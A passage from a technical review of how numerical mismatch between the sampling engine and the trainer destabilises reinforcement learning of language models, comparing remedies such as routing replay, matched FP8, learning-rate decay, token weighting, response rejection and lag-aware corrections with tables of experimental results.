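| vLLM and TorchTitan | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 | training run |
| IsoExec | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.25 | training step |
| Detent | several models | up to 1.18 | training step |

The benefit depends on how large the mismatch was. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. But he also cites a run by the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2. The KL divergence in that run was about 0.013, nearly nine times what Ma and colleagues measured on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed at around step 20. With bitwise-consistent programs, clipping discarded nothing and the run was stable. Clipping that removes so many tokens is a good reason to check for a numerical fault before adjusting the clipping limits.

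### Replaying the sampler's expert choices

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the extra mismatch comes from the choice of experts for each token, so engineers can correct that choice alone. In Ma and colleagues' method, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), the sampler records which experts it used for each token at each layer, and the trainer then sends the token to the same experts.

The trainer still computes its own mixing weights. If s_i is its score for expert i, and m_i is 1 for the experts that the sampler used and 0 for the rest, the output of expert i counts with weight

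m_i exp(s_i) / Σ m_j exp(s_j).

Suppose each token goes to two experts, and the trainer's scores are 2.00 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.01 for C. On its own, the trainer would choose A and C. If rounding led the sampler to choose A and B, replay makes the trainer use A and B with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because these weights depend on the trainer's scores, the router still receives a gradient.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay halved the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of the dense Qwen3-8B. Replay also made tokens with very different probabilities in the two programs about ten times rarer. The engine can store the recorded choices with its saved results for earlier text, so it does not have to recompute them in multi-turn tasks. Throughput fell by 3.45%.

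Ma and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on mathematics for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch. Each score is a run's best average over four benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Collapse at step | Base model | Collapse at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | 60 | 61.7 | 105 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | 105 | 69.2 | none |
| GRPO with replay | 71.8 | none | 70.7 | none |
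| GRPO with TIS and replay | 70.1 | none | 69.2 | none |

Adding TIS to replay did not help in these runs. Each row shows a single run per model, so the small differences between stable runs mean little, but the pattern of collapses is clear evidence for replay. Replay also prevented a collapse on the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite and on software engineering tasks, where GRPO without replay failed after about 90 steps.

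Replay does not always make the corrections redundant. The Qwen team's run with replay but no token weight, in which the sampler used 8-bit arithmetic and the trainer used 16-bit, failed quickly. Replay fixes which experts are used but does not remove the rounding errors inside each expert, and these are much larger when the sampler and trainer use different precisions.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish the Routing Replay that the Qwen team used with GRPO from R3 by the source of the recorded routing choices. Routing Replay records the trainer's choices at the old weights, so it cancels only the routing changes that weight updates cause. With a single update per batch there are no such changes, and the method has no effect. R3 records the sampler's choices, so it also cancels routing differences between the sampler and the trainer.

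In both methods, the trainer computes p with the recorded experts, which can differ from the ones its own router would now pick. Replay therefore reduces the mismatch partly by changing the distribution the trainer optimises. The record is also harder to use when new weights arrive in the middle of a response, because it then mixes choices from several versions of the router.

### Quantising both programs in the same way

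Developers who want an 8-bit sampler can remove much of the mismatch by making the trainer's forward pass 8-bit as well. In *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), the sampler and trainer quantise the weights and activations of the linear layers to FP8 in the same way, while the trainer keeps a bf16 master copy of the weights. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.2% with both programs in bf16, 13.0% with only the sampler in FP8, and 25.2% with both in FP8. Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.9% with bf16 and 55.9% with matched FP8, and did not converge with mismatched formats. Matched FP8 made a training step on an 8-billion-parameter model 1.16 times as fast as bf16. Xi and colleagues attribute the failures to errors that build up over long responses, but the failures do not consistently follow length, since the mismatched Qwen2.5-7B run converged at 16,000 tokens. They also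 list no separate run with TIS, which worked with an FP8 sampler in the verl documentation's example, so the comparison favours matching only over using no correction.

### A mismatch that grows during training

Several experiments show that the effect of rounding errors depends on the weights, so it can change during training. In the bf16 runs of the FP16 comparison, the mismatch grew before each collapse, until some tokens had a probability near one in one program and near zero in the other at identical weights. Ma and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow. After 60 steps of GRPO on the fine-tuned model, probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens, compared with less than 0.01% in the runs with replay.

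Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is partly an optimisation problem. In their uncorrected run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm had also been rising, although the useful part of a gradient should shrink as the model fits its training data, so they infer that noise made up a growing share of each update. When they lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed low. They hypothesise that noisy updates move the weights into regions where the output is more sensitive to small changes, so the same rounding errors have larger effects.

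The inequality that Li and Liu use implies that halving the learning rate cuts the harm from noise to a quarter, but only halves the step's progress and the main effect of bias. A lower rate slows a misdirected update without changing its direction, so this argument supports the schedule much more as a remedy for noise than for drift.

A low rate throughout would waste the early steps, when training is still healthy, so Zhang and colleagues lower it only later. Their signal is the surge in response length, which appeared in both models they trained. The schedule works as follows:

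1. Training starts at a rate of 10⁻⁶, and the developer notes the step at which the average response length surges.
2. The decay period is about 1.8 times the number of that step.
3. The rate halves at the end of each decay period until it reaches a tenth of its initial value.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the surge came near step 110, and a decay period of 204 steps kept training stable. A period of 125 steps also worked, but one of 250 only delayed the collapse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the surge came near step 90, and a period of 160 steps was the best of the three tested. The number of passes through the data would have been a poor substitute for this signal, because a run on only a quarter of the data still collapsed, somewhat later than with the full set.

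The schedule also stabilised runs in which other remedies had failed. One importance sampling correction, which masked tokens with ratios above 2, had only postponed the collapse, but adding the schedule kept the run stable. A run in FP16 collapsed much as the bf16 run had, until the schedule was added. TIS had prevented a collapse by itself, but with the schedule it reached higher accuracy and showed smaller spikes in the mismatch.

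The FP16 failure shows that switching formats is not a reliable fix, contrary to what the earlier comparison suggested. The two experiments used different models, hardware and numbers of updates per batch, and neither team isolated the reason their results differed. FP16 reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them, so they can still grow if training makes the model more sensitive.

The factor of 1.8 has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues derived it from the same two runs they used to demonstrate it. Those runs used two models from one family and one set of problems. A developer with another model could reasonably use a surge in length as a warning, but would have to find the right decay period by experiment.

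Numerical repairs can still help even though the mismatch grows during training. Replay kept the mismatch small throughout training with a constant learning rate, and a bitwise-consistent engine keeps it at zero however the weights change. The most likely explanation combines both accounts. Rounding creates a small mismatch, the mismatch distorts the updates, and the distorted updates make the model more sensitive to rounding. Either a numerical repair or a lower learning rate can interrupt this loop. *Beyond Precision* does not include a bitwise-consistent run, which would show whether noise alone can also cause the collapse.

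### The reply from those who correct

Making the sampler agree exactly with the trainer sacrifices some speed, which is why developers use a separate sampler in the first place, as Yao and colleagues point out in their argument for TIS. If generation takes 70% of a training step and Thinking Machines Lab's kernels make it take 1.6 times as long, the whole step takes about 42% longer. Weighting tokens using the sampler's logged probabilities adds almost no time.

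This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In the training experiments, Detent's sampler took 1.03 times the standard time per token, and a full step took at most 1.18 times the standard time. The remaining drawback is largely the engineering effort. Each new kernel, model design or GPU generation can break the agreement, and Jiang still lists Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, sparse attention and one form of 8-bit mixture-of-experts model as future work. A correction, by contrast, works with whatever programs a developer already has.

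Exact agreement also doesn't correct for policy lag. It sets the engine factor p_old/q to one but leaves the lag factor p/p_old unchanged. The vLLM and IsoExec experiments avoided most of this lag by running the sampler and the trainer in turn, which the vLLM team says is uncommon in large runs. An asynchronous system with perfectly matched programs would still need to clip, weight or mask its stale samples. However, it would not need to store the old weights or run them again to compute p_old. If the weights did not change partway through a response, the sampler's logged q is exactly the probability that the trainer would have computed at the old weights.

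## Whether corrections can match training without engine mismatch

Most tests compare a correction with other corrections or with an uncorrected run. Even the best run may fall short of what the same model would have learned with no mismatch, so these tests don't measure how much of the harm from mismatch a correction removes. A run using an engine that agrees exactly with the trainer provides the missing baseline. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong et al., 2026) introduces such an engine, VeXact, and uses it to test whether engine mismatch alone can make training collapse and how closely common corrections approach a run without it.

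### Collapse with only the engine changed

VeXact runs the same model code as the FSDP trainer and uses batch-invariant kernels, so q and p_old are bitwise identical. With vLLM, the two differ little on average but considerably for a few tokens. In one training run, the largest gap in log-probability reached about 1, a ratio of 2.7. The most likely token can also differ between vLLM and the trainer. In an answer to a competition problem, Qwen3-8B under vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave a probability of 56% to a colon and a line break.

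In the cleanest test, Zhong and colleagues used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch. This setup has no policy lag from mini-batches and no clip that might hide or distort the effect of the mismatch. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280.

| Reward | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
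|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

Training the dense Qwen3-1.7B was also unstable with vLLM and much more stable with VeXact. The runs differed only in the engine, so mismatch alone can destabilize training.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues left open whether noisy updates could cause a collapse without any mismatch. The VeXact runs had noisy gradients because they trained on sampled responses, but they stayed stable, so noise alone was not enough to cause a collapse in these settings. The vLLM run declined only after more than 250 steps, which may explain why Jiang saw no meaningful gain from matched engines in 50 steps.

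### How much mismatch breaks a run

In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the mismatch while training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for 200 steps with REINFORCE and GRPO, without any correction. Their baseline sampler, ordinary vLLM, had a KL divergence of 0.0008 per token from the trainer. The table shows how accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems changed with three other samplers.

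| Sampler | KL relative to ordinary vLLM | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, first and last layers in bf16 | about 12 times | fell 63 points | did not break |
| 4-bit weights and activations, first layer's cache in bf16 | about 60 times | fell 59 points | fell 15 points |
| Random noise added to the weights | about 120 times | fell 21 points | broke, with more answers reaching the length limit |

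REINFORCE lost the most accuracy with the smallest of these three mismatches, so average KL divergence poorly predicts how much accuracy will be lost with a particular sampler. Neither baseline run had measurably improved held-out accuracy by step 100, so the experiment measures whether training fails rather than how well the model learns.

Score centering prevented the failures in the cases tested, which covered one sampler for each method. It raised held-out accuracy by 61 points for REINFORCE at step 100 and by 16.5 points for GRPO at step 200. A control run that computed the centering term without applying it still failed. These results are good evidence that drift contributed to the failures, and they come from a different team and a larger dense model than the original centering experiments.

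The same three samplers did no meaningful harm to on-policy distillation, in which a fixed teacher model scores every token of the student's responses. In distillation, the advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so it shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher, and the error from the mismatch shrinks with it. With a constant reward R, the error in the expected update to the logits is R(q − p), which may not shrink even as the model improves. How much mismatch a run can tolerate therefore depends on the training objective as well as the engine.

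### Why recomputation fails

Zhong and colleagues also compared recomputation with bypass by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Recomputation puts p_old in the PPO ratio, while bypass uses the sampler's logged q. The runs made four updates per batch and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM with recomputation | fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
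| vLLM with bypass | declined to about 0.4 but did not fall to zero |

VeXact was also the more stable engine when the comparison was repeated with two other random seeds, another set of problems and a small Llama model.

Recomputation leaves q out of the loss. To find the consequence, Zhong and colleagues measured each unclipped token's contribution to the loss as

−(r − 1) A,

where r is the ratio in the PPO objective and A is the advantage. This has the same gradient as −rA but is zero when r is one. When they calculated it with r = p/q, the average stayed near zero. With r = p/p_old, tokens with positive and negative advantages moved apart, and the upward shift was larger for negative ones. With VeXact, the two calculations agreed.

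A choice between two tokens shows how such a skew can arise. Suppose the sampler draws them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the trainer gives each 50% at the same weights, and an update moves the trainer to 55% and 45%. The ratios p/p_old are then 1.1 and 0.9, and they average 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02 over the sampler's draws. The average contribution is +0.005 if both tokens have an advantage of −0.25, and −0.015 if both have an advantage of 0.75. With p/q, both contributions would be zero, because those ratios always average exactly one over the sampler's draws.

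The gradient is skewed for the same reason. Even when both tokens earn the same reward, the update favours one of them, and score centering removes this drift. The measurement alone does not prove that the skew caused the collapse, but the skew was present before any warning sign appeared in the gradient norm.

### Why the average KL gave no warning

Many teams monitor the KL divergence to catch a failing run early. Zhong and colleagues estimated it from the PPO ratio r in two ways, as the average of −log r and as the average of r − 1 − log r. Under recomputation, both estimates stayed nearly flat and close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, although the reward had already dropped by half.

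An estimate based on r = p/p_old measures how far the updates have moved the trainer. It leaves out the divergence between the sampler and the trainer at the old weights, which is 0.020 in the example with two tokens. In that example, the average of r − 1 − log r is about 0.005, and the average of −log r is −0.015 because positive and negative terms cancel. Such an estimate can stay small while the trainer moves slowly in a bad direction.

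Under bypass, where the ratio contains q, both estimates rose noticeably. So a developer who uses recomputation should also track the divergence between q and p_old. That check would still be incomplete, because a KL divergence ignores the advantages and can't show whether the errors favour right or wrong answers.

### Why bypass fails

Bypass puts the correct probability in the denominator, so it avoids the skew that recomputation adds. Zhong and colleagues attribute its failure to the numerator. The gradient comes from the trainer's arithmetic, so an update can improve the trainer's policy without improving the sampler's.

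In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, recalculating the log-probabilities of earlier responses after an update showed that 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with the mismatched engine and none did with VeXact. A token moved the wrong way if its log-probability fell despite a positive advantage or rose despite a negative one.

The contrast shows that the mismatch caused the wrong-way changes, but the percentage does not measure their size. One update changes most log-probabilities so little that rounding error can be larger than the change. When it is much larger, the token would appear to move the wrong way about half the time, so 17.3% could mean that this happened to about a third of the tokens. If these errors were random, they would largely cancel over many updates.

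The clip is another possible cause. Yao and colleagues found that when the PPO clip is applied to p/q, engine mismatch alone can stop a token's gradient on the first update of a batch. The bypass runs had this flaw too. The corrected runs that came closest to VeXact also computed their gradients with the trainer's arithmetic, so improving the trainer's policy cannot by itself make a run fail.

### Truncating tokens and rejecting responses

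Zhong and colleagues then added corrections to the vLLM runs, including token truncation and sequence rejection. Token truncation weights each token by p_old/q, capped at 2. Sequence rejection drops a response when its tokens' ratios indicate too much mismatch. They tried rejecting by the engine ratio, p_old/q, and by the policy ratio, p/q.

| Correction | Ratio inside the PPO clip | Token weight | Ratio used for rejection |
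|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection by policy ratio | p/q | none | p/q |
| Rejection by engine ratio | p/q | none | p_old/q |
| Truncation and rejection | p/p_old | min(p_old/q, 2) | p_old/q |

Rejecting responses by the engine ratio gave a higher reward than rejecting them by the policy ratio. On the first of the four updates to a batch, p equals p_old, so the two rules reject the same responses. They differ only on the later updates, when p/q also includes the change from the earlier updates. Rejecting a response for that change interferes with the clip, which already limits the size of the update.

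The combination of truncation and rejection tracked VeXact most closely. It worked about equally well with two different rejection statistics, the sum of r − 1 − log r over the response's tokens and the sum of −log r. The first counts probability gaps in both directions as mismatch, while the second can reject a response only if the sampler gave it a higher probability than the trainer did. Their similar results suggest that the sampler gave most of the harmful responses a higher probability than the trainer did, although Zhong and colleagues did not test that.

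In this setting, corrections can come close to training without engine mismatch. The ablation does not show which part of the combination caused the improvement, because none of its runs used truncation without rejection. The combined runs also clipped p/p_old, while the runs with rejection alone clipped p/q, so part of the improvement may come from clipping a different ratio.

Other experiments suggest that token weights can sometimes be enough to match training without mismatch. In Thinking Machines Lab's comparison, a run with importance weights trained as smoothly as one with identical engines. In 40-step runs with an 8-bit sampler, Li, Zhou and Lan found that truncated token weights kept the model as close to mismatch-free training as two independent mismatch-free runs were to each other. Both experiments were much shorter than the 1,665 steps it took for the run with recomputation to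 collapse completely.

The case for adding rejection is that a single token can spoil a response. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that represents several kinds of media as discrete tokens, describes collapses triggered by a few tokens or even one. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 40%, while the trainer gave it as little as 1%. Elsewhere in the response, the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differed by about 0.1 percentage points. Strict filtering kept these responses out of training.

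Such a token has a ratio of 0.025, so a token weight nearly removes it but keeps the text that follows. Rejection removes both. However, a filter based on the average mismatch can fail to reject a long response that contains the token. The token raises the average of r − 1 − log r by 0.0027 in a response of 1,000 tokens, enough to exceed a threshold of 0.001, but by only 0.0003 in a response of 8,192 tokens.

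Weighting whole responses by their sequence ratios would correct the mismatch exactly, but it is impractical when the mismatch is large. Yu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even at their smallest noise level, about 10²⁷ weighted responses would be needed to provide as much information as one unweighted response. Rejection doesn't make this exact correction. It removes responses for which the two programs' probabilities differ too much, and can discard useful responses in the process.

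### Thresholds and untested settings

Zhong and colleagues argue that without a reference such as VeXact, developers must choose the thresholds largely by trial and error. A rising reward shows that a run is healthy, but not how much better it would be without the mismatch. Most teams have no such reference for their own model and hardware, and a team that has one could train with it if it is fast enough.

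But the experiment took its cap of 2 and rejection threshold of 0.001 from earlier work, and the combination tracked VeXact without further tuning. This is encouraging for teams that can't build an exact engine, though the same values might fail elsewhere. Copying the threshold also requires care, because the paper's formulas add the mismatch over all tokens, while the work on Trust Region Masking used 0.001 as a limit on the average. If the average mismatch were 0.0005 per token, a response of 2,000 tokens would have a total mismatch of 1, so a limit of 0.001 on the total would reject almost every long response.

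The ablation covered only a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Mixture-of-experts models have a much heavier tail of mismatched tokens, but Zhong and colleagues did not test any correction on the 30-billion-parameter model of this kind. Yu and colleagues compared token corrections on three mixture-of-experts models, but did not include a mismatch-free run. Their results therefore rank the corrections but don't show how much accuracy is still lost with the best one.

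### The sampler's policy as the objective

A correction can match a run without engine mismatch only if it improves the policy that people will use. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that people will use the sampler's policy, and that raising the expected reward of the trainer's policy does not guarantee that the sampler's will rise too.

Let J be the expected reward of a policy, and let p′ and q′ be the trainer's and the sampler's distributions after an update and a copy of the new weights. The sampler's improvement is

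J(q′) − J(q) = [J(q′) − J(p′)] + [J(p′) − J(p_old)] + [J(p_old) − J(q)].

Suppose an update raises the trainer's success rate from 55% to 57%, while the success rate of the sampler, the policy that writes the answers, falls from 50% to 49%. The three terms are −8 percentage points (the sampler's rate minus the trainer's after the update), +2 (the trainer's gain) and +5 (the trainer's rate minus the sampler's before the update), which add up to the sampler's change of −1.

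Their method, monotonic inference policy update (MIPU), has two steps:

1. The trainer makes an update with truncated token weights. The last two terms add up to J(p′) − J(q), the trainer's new reward minus the sampler's old one, and the weighted loss approximates this difference.
2. The system copies the weights to the sampler, which answers a batch of validation problems. If these answers suggest that the sampler has fallen too far behind the trainer, the system restores the previous weights and optimiser state.

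The test in the second step averages −sA over the validation responses, where s is the geometric mean of p′/q′ over a response's tokens and A is the advantage. This average is negative when the trainer favours the correct answers more than the sampler does. The system rejects the update if the average is below a chosen limit.

This test is only a warning signal, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The geometric mean is far closer to one than the exact sequence ratio, so the result does not estimate the size of the gap in reward. The test also covers only the first of the three terms, so an update that makes both policies equally worse would pass. The mean reward on the validation problems would measure the sampler's performance directly, but it is too noisy to judge single updates. With 500 independent answers and a success rate of 50%, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which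 is probably larger than the change from one update.

Liang and colleagues trained two models with an FP8 sampler. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42 | 50.86 |
| Masking by mismatch | 63.42 | 51.73 |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.66 | 52.23 |
| Truncated token weights only | 65.36 | not tested |
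| Validation test only | 62.81 | not tested |
| MIPU | 66.71 | 53.97 |

MIPU remained stable to the end of training on both models, while GRPO, masking and learning-rate decay eventually collapsed or declined sharply. Because learning-rate decay failed here, the schedule from *Beyond Precision* may not be enough when the sampler uses 8-bit arithmetic.

Rejecting updates could help just by slowing training, so Liang and colleagues also ran a control that rejected updates at random. The control rejected 67% of updates, compared with 53.5% for the validation test over the same period, and training still collapsed. The test therefore identifies harmful updates better than chance. But it takes a lot of computation, because it discards about half the updates and each check needs another batch of responses. By comparison, Jiang's matched engines lengthened a training step by 25%, though they don't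 handle an 8-bit sampler with a 16-bit trainer.

### Using the trainer to estimate the sampler's gradient

MIPU still computes updates for the trainer's policy and then checks their effect on the sampler. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, change the target of the gradient itself. The gradient of the sampler's expected reward is

E_q[R(y) ∇log q(y)],

with the derivative taken with respect to the sampler's weights. The responses already come from q, so this objective needs no importance weights. The errors in prefixes and continuations that token weights leave uncorrected also disappear, because the sampler's own text is now the right text to average over. The remaining difficulty is that an inference engine cannot compute ∇log q, so the trainer has to approximate it.

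Their method records the sampler's intermediate results at every layer and inserts them into the trainer's forward pass. If h_p and h_q are the results that the trainer and the sampler compute at a layer, the trainer uses

h_p + stop(h_q − h_p),

where "stop" tells the software to treat the difference as a constant. The value is therefore exactly h_q, but the gradient flows through h_p. For mixture-of-experts models, the method also replays the sampler's expert choices.

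If the trainer replays only the logits, the result is mathematically identical to score centering over the full vocabulary. So besides removing drift from the trainer's update, centering gives the exact gradient of the sampler's log-probability with respect to the sampler's logits. Errors in the earlier layers remain, and replaying the intermediate results is meant to reduce them.

Aghajohari and colleagues measured these errors in a case where they could calculate the sampler's true gradient. The sampler was a copy of Qwen3-0.6B with slightly perturbed weights, so ordinary training software could differentiate it. Over the last 20 steps, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients in the model's first layer averaged 0.76 with full replay, 0.49 with logits alone, 0.43 with score centering limited to the most likely tokens, and 0.37 with TIS added to that centering.

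In larger runs, the sampler used 8-bit weights and activations and a 4-bit cache. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. After 600 steps, it solved 55.9% of the validation puzzles with replay and 45.6% with centering. The replay run also gave less weight to tokens for which the two programs' intermediate results pointed in different directions. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, replay took longer to reach the same final reward as centering and needed this extra weighting to avoid a collapse.

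Adding TIS to centering slowed learning in both 4-billion-parameter settings and prevented learning on the larger model. This would be expected if the sampler's policy is the target, because reweighting towards p would then correct for something that is not an error. But TIS improved centering on a small model with an 8-bit sampler. The large-model experiment was also unusual, because its crude 4-bit cache had cut the model's accuracy from 37% to 4% before training began.

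Replay needs far more data from the sampler than logging probabilities does. A batch of 256 responses of 8,192 tokens each can produce 370 gigabytes of intermediate results. Aghajohari and colleagues overlapped the transfers with computation, which kept total training time about the same as with centering.

The choice between optimizing the sampler's policy and the trainer's depends on how the developer will deploy the model. If users will get the same 4-bit engine that generated the training data, it makes sense to improve that engine's answers, and a gain that appears only in the trainer is useless. If the developer uses a 4-bit sampler only to save time and will serve the model in 16-bit arithmetic, the trainer's policy may be closer to the final product. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained their distilled models with faster samplers and tested them with the standard 16-bit engine. A method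 that adapts the weights to one sampler's rounding errors could score well with that sampler but lose some of the gain in 16-bit deployment.

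## Why stale weights and engine errors need different corrections

A correction that works well against engine mismatch can fail against policy lag, and vice versa. Marek and Ryabinin found score centering the best single correction for a quantised sampler, but it fell behind when the sampler ran at full precision with old weights. PPO's clip still worked with old weights but failed with the quantised sampler. In October 2026, Li, Zhou and Lan proposed that the difference arises because engine mismatch stays about the same size during training and so distorts every update by a similar amount, while policy lag comes from the updates themselves. A distorted update therefore increases the lag, which distorts the next update more.

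### Measuring the two sources separately

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the score-centering experiments, for 40 steps of 512 responses each. One sampler ran in FP8 with current weights, a second ran in bf16 with the model's initial weights throughout, and a third ran in FP8 with the initial weights. They computed p_old with an extra pass of the trainer at the sampler's weights, which let them split the logarithm of each token ratio into a part due to lag and a part due to the engine.

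The engine part of the mismatch stayed near 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token with the FP8 sampler, a ratio of about 1.02. With the stale sampler, the part caused by weight lag grew about 100-fold, and its sum over a response grew by about 0.7 nats per step.

A large error is not harmful in itself. Over long responses, the FP8 errors added up to 8.9 nats, so the two programs' probabilities for a whole response differed by a factor of about 7,000, but the bias left in the update after centering was no larger than the gradient noise. The lag produced errors of a similar total size, and these did damage because they were correlated with the gradient that had produced them.

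The claim that engine mismatch stays constant may not hold in longer runs or in other models. Ma and colleagues saw the mismatch grow enormously within 60 steps in a mixture-of-experts model, and Zhang and colleagues saw it surge in a dense one. Li and colleagues also report constant engine mismatch in the runs that combined it with stale weights, but this follows from their set-up, because engine mismatch depends only on the sampler's weights, which never changed.

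### The comparison over 40 steps

Li and colleagues judged each correction by the KL divergence between the trained model and one trained on-policy, that is, on fresh responses from a bf16 sampler. They divided this by the divergence between two independent on-policy runs, so a deviation of 1 is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B at step 40, averaged over three runs. TIS has a cap of 2, and accuracy is in percent.

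| Correction | FP8: deviation | FP8: accuracy | Stale: deviation | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 14.3 | 26.2 | 699 | 0.0 |
| TIS | 0.74 | 43.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| TIS with centering | 1.11 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 |

On-policy training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. With the FP8 sampler, TIS and centering both matched on-policy training to within the variation between runs. With the stale sampler, centering ended 32 times as far from on-policy training as a second on-policy run would, and the best combination lost 14 points of accuracy. The test set had only 64 problems with eight answers each, so differences of a point or two mean little.

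### How lag feeds back

Let Δ be the distance the trainer's weights have moved since the last copy to the sampler. To first order, a token's lag is Δ multiplied by its score. If g is the on-policy gradient and b the bias that a correction leaves, a step with learning rate η gives

Δ_next = Δ + η(g + b), with b ≈ −MΔ,

where M is a matrix that depends on the correction. Along a direction in which M acts like a number λ, every step multiplies the existing distance by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is −0.1, a distance of 1 grows to about 45 in 40 steps. A constant bias of 0.1 per step would add only 4. Copying the weights to the sampler sets Δ back to zero and ends the growth.

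Centering removes the drift but leaves four errors. The sampler reaches some prefixes too often and others too rarely, and it also generates the rest of each response. Centering counts each next token with the sampler's probability instead of the trainer's, and it estimates the unlikely tokens outside the stored 128. Token weights also leave the prefix and continuation errors, but they correct the next token's probability as long as its ratio stays below the cap.

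Centering does not correct that next-token error, so this part of the loop remains. The update still promotes good tokens that the trainer already favours, and it still penalises bad tokens at full strength after the trainer has made them unlikely. As a result, the trainer keeps moving away from the sampler. A token weight shrinks each penalty in proportion to p. At step 20 of the stale runs with centering, the average lag was −0.66 nats on tokens with a negative advantage and −0.37 on tokens with a positive one. With TIS, the two averages agreed.

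Li and colleagues tested for the feedback loop by halving the learning rate. If the bias is constant, the extra distance travelled under centering should be proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, while a loop should add a quadratic term. The quadratic term was positive in all six fits, and including it raised the share of variation explained from 0.90 to 0.987. Any distortion that grows with distance would also bend the curve upwards, so the result is stronger evidence for feedback in general than for the specific next-token error.

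The theory predicted the bias itself less accurately. Up to step 20, the cosine similarity between the predicted and measured directions was at most 0.55, mainly because of the prefix error, which centering and token weights share. The predicted size was up to 3,400 times the measured size. Using exact weights instead of the first-order approximation reduced that factor to less than 8 but made the predicted direction less accurate.

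### Where token weights stop working

Token-level importance weights break the loop only while the ratios stay close to one. On Qwen3-1.7B, whose parameters changed more per step, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11. The deviation of truncated importance sampling (TIS) rose from 1.4 at step 10 to 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. The run ended at 0.5% accuracy.

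The average lag was a poor predictor of when the effective sample size would fall to one half. If lags followed a normal distribution with mean μ, their variance would have to be −2μ for the ratios to average one, and the effective sample size would be exp(2μ). It would then reach one half at an average lag of −0.35 nats, which the run passed at step 14. It actually reached one half at −0.15 nats, because a few tokens had much larger ratios than normally distributed lags would produce.

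The threshold of one half comes from observation and has no proof. Li and colleagues saved the larger model every five steps, so they can only place the start of the failure between steps 10 and 15. They used one half as the trigger in all later experiments and did not report other values.

### Which weights the PPO clip refers to

On Qwen3-0.6B, PPO had the largest deviation of any correction under staleness, although it had survived staleness in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments. The results differ because Li and colleagues' PPO runs divided p by the trainer's probability just before each batch. That ratio leaves out lag from earlier batches, so the clip limits only how far p moves within the current batch.

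Marek and Ryabinin clipped p/q, which is almost the same as p/p_old when the sampler runs at full precision. Their clip therefore stopped a token's gradient once the trainer had moved too far from the sampler. This resolves the conflict over stale weights, but the evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues tested a clip against the sampler's weights only inside their own method, which also centres the scores.

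They attribute the failures under quantisation to engine mismatch lying outside the clipped ratio. That explanation fits a clip on p/p_old, but not Marek and Ryabinin's runs, where the clipped ratio was p/q and so included the engine mismatch. A likelier cause in those runs is the one Yao and colleagues identified, in which rounding errors push tokens past the clipping limits and the clip needlessly discards them.

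### Centre, clip and refresh

The *discrepancy-lag correction* (DLC) of Li and colleagues treats each source separately. Let ρ = p/p_old be the lag ratio, and let m be 0 for tokens that the PPO clip drops and 1 for the rest. The update for each token is

A · (mρ ∇log p − E_q[mρ ∇log p]).

The weight ρ corrects for lag, and the subtracted average removes the drift that engine mismatch would cause. Without lag, DLC reduces to score centering. When the effective sample size of ρ falls below one half, the system copies the trainer's weights to the sampler. The table shows results on Qwen3-1.7B with a stale sampler.

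| Correction | Deviation at step 20 | Deviation at step 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57.6 |
| Score centering | 11.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| TIS | 23.8 | 115 | 0.5 |
| TIS with the same refresh rule | 2.7 | 2.6 | 36.6 |
| DLC | 1.1 | 0.6 | 51.9 |

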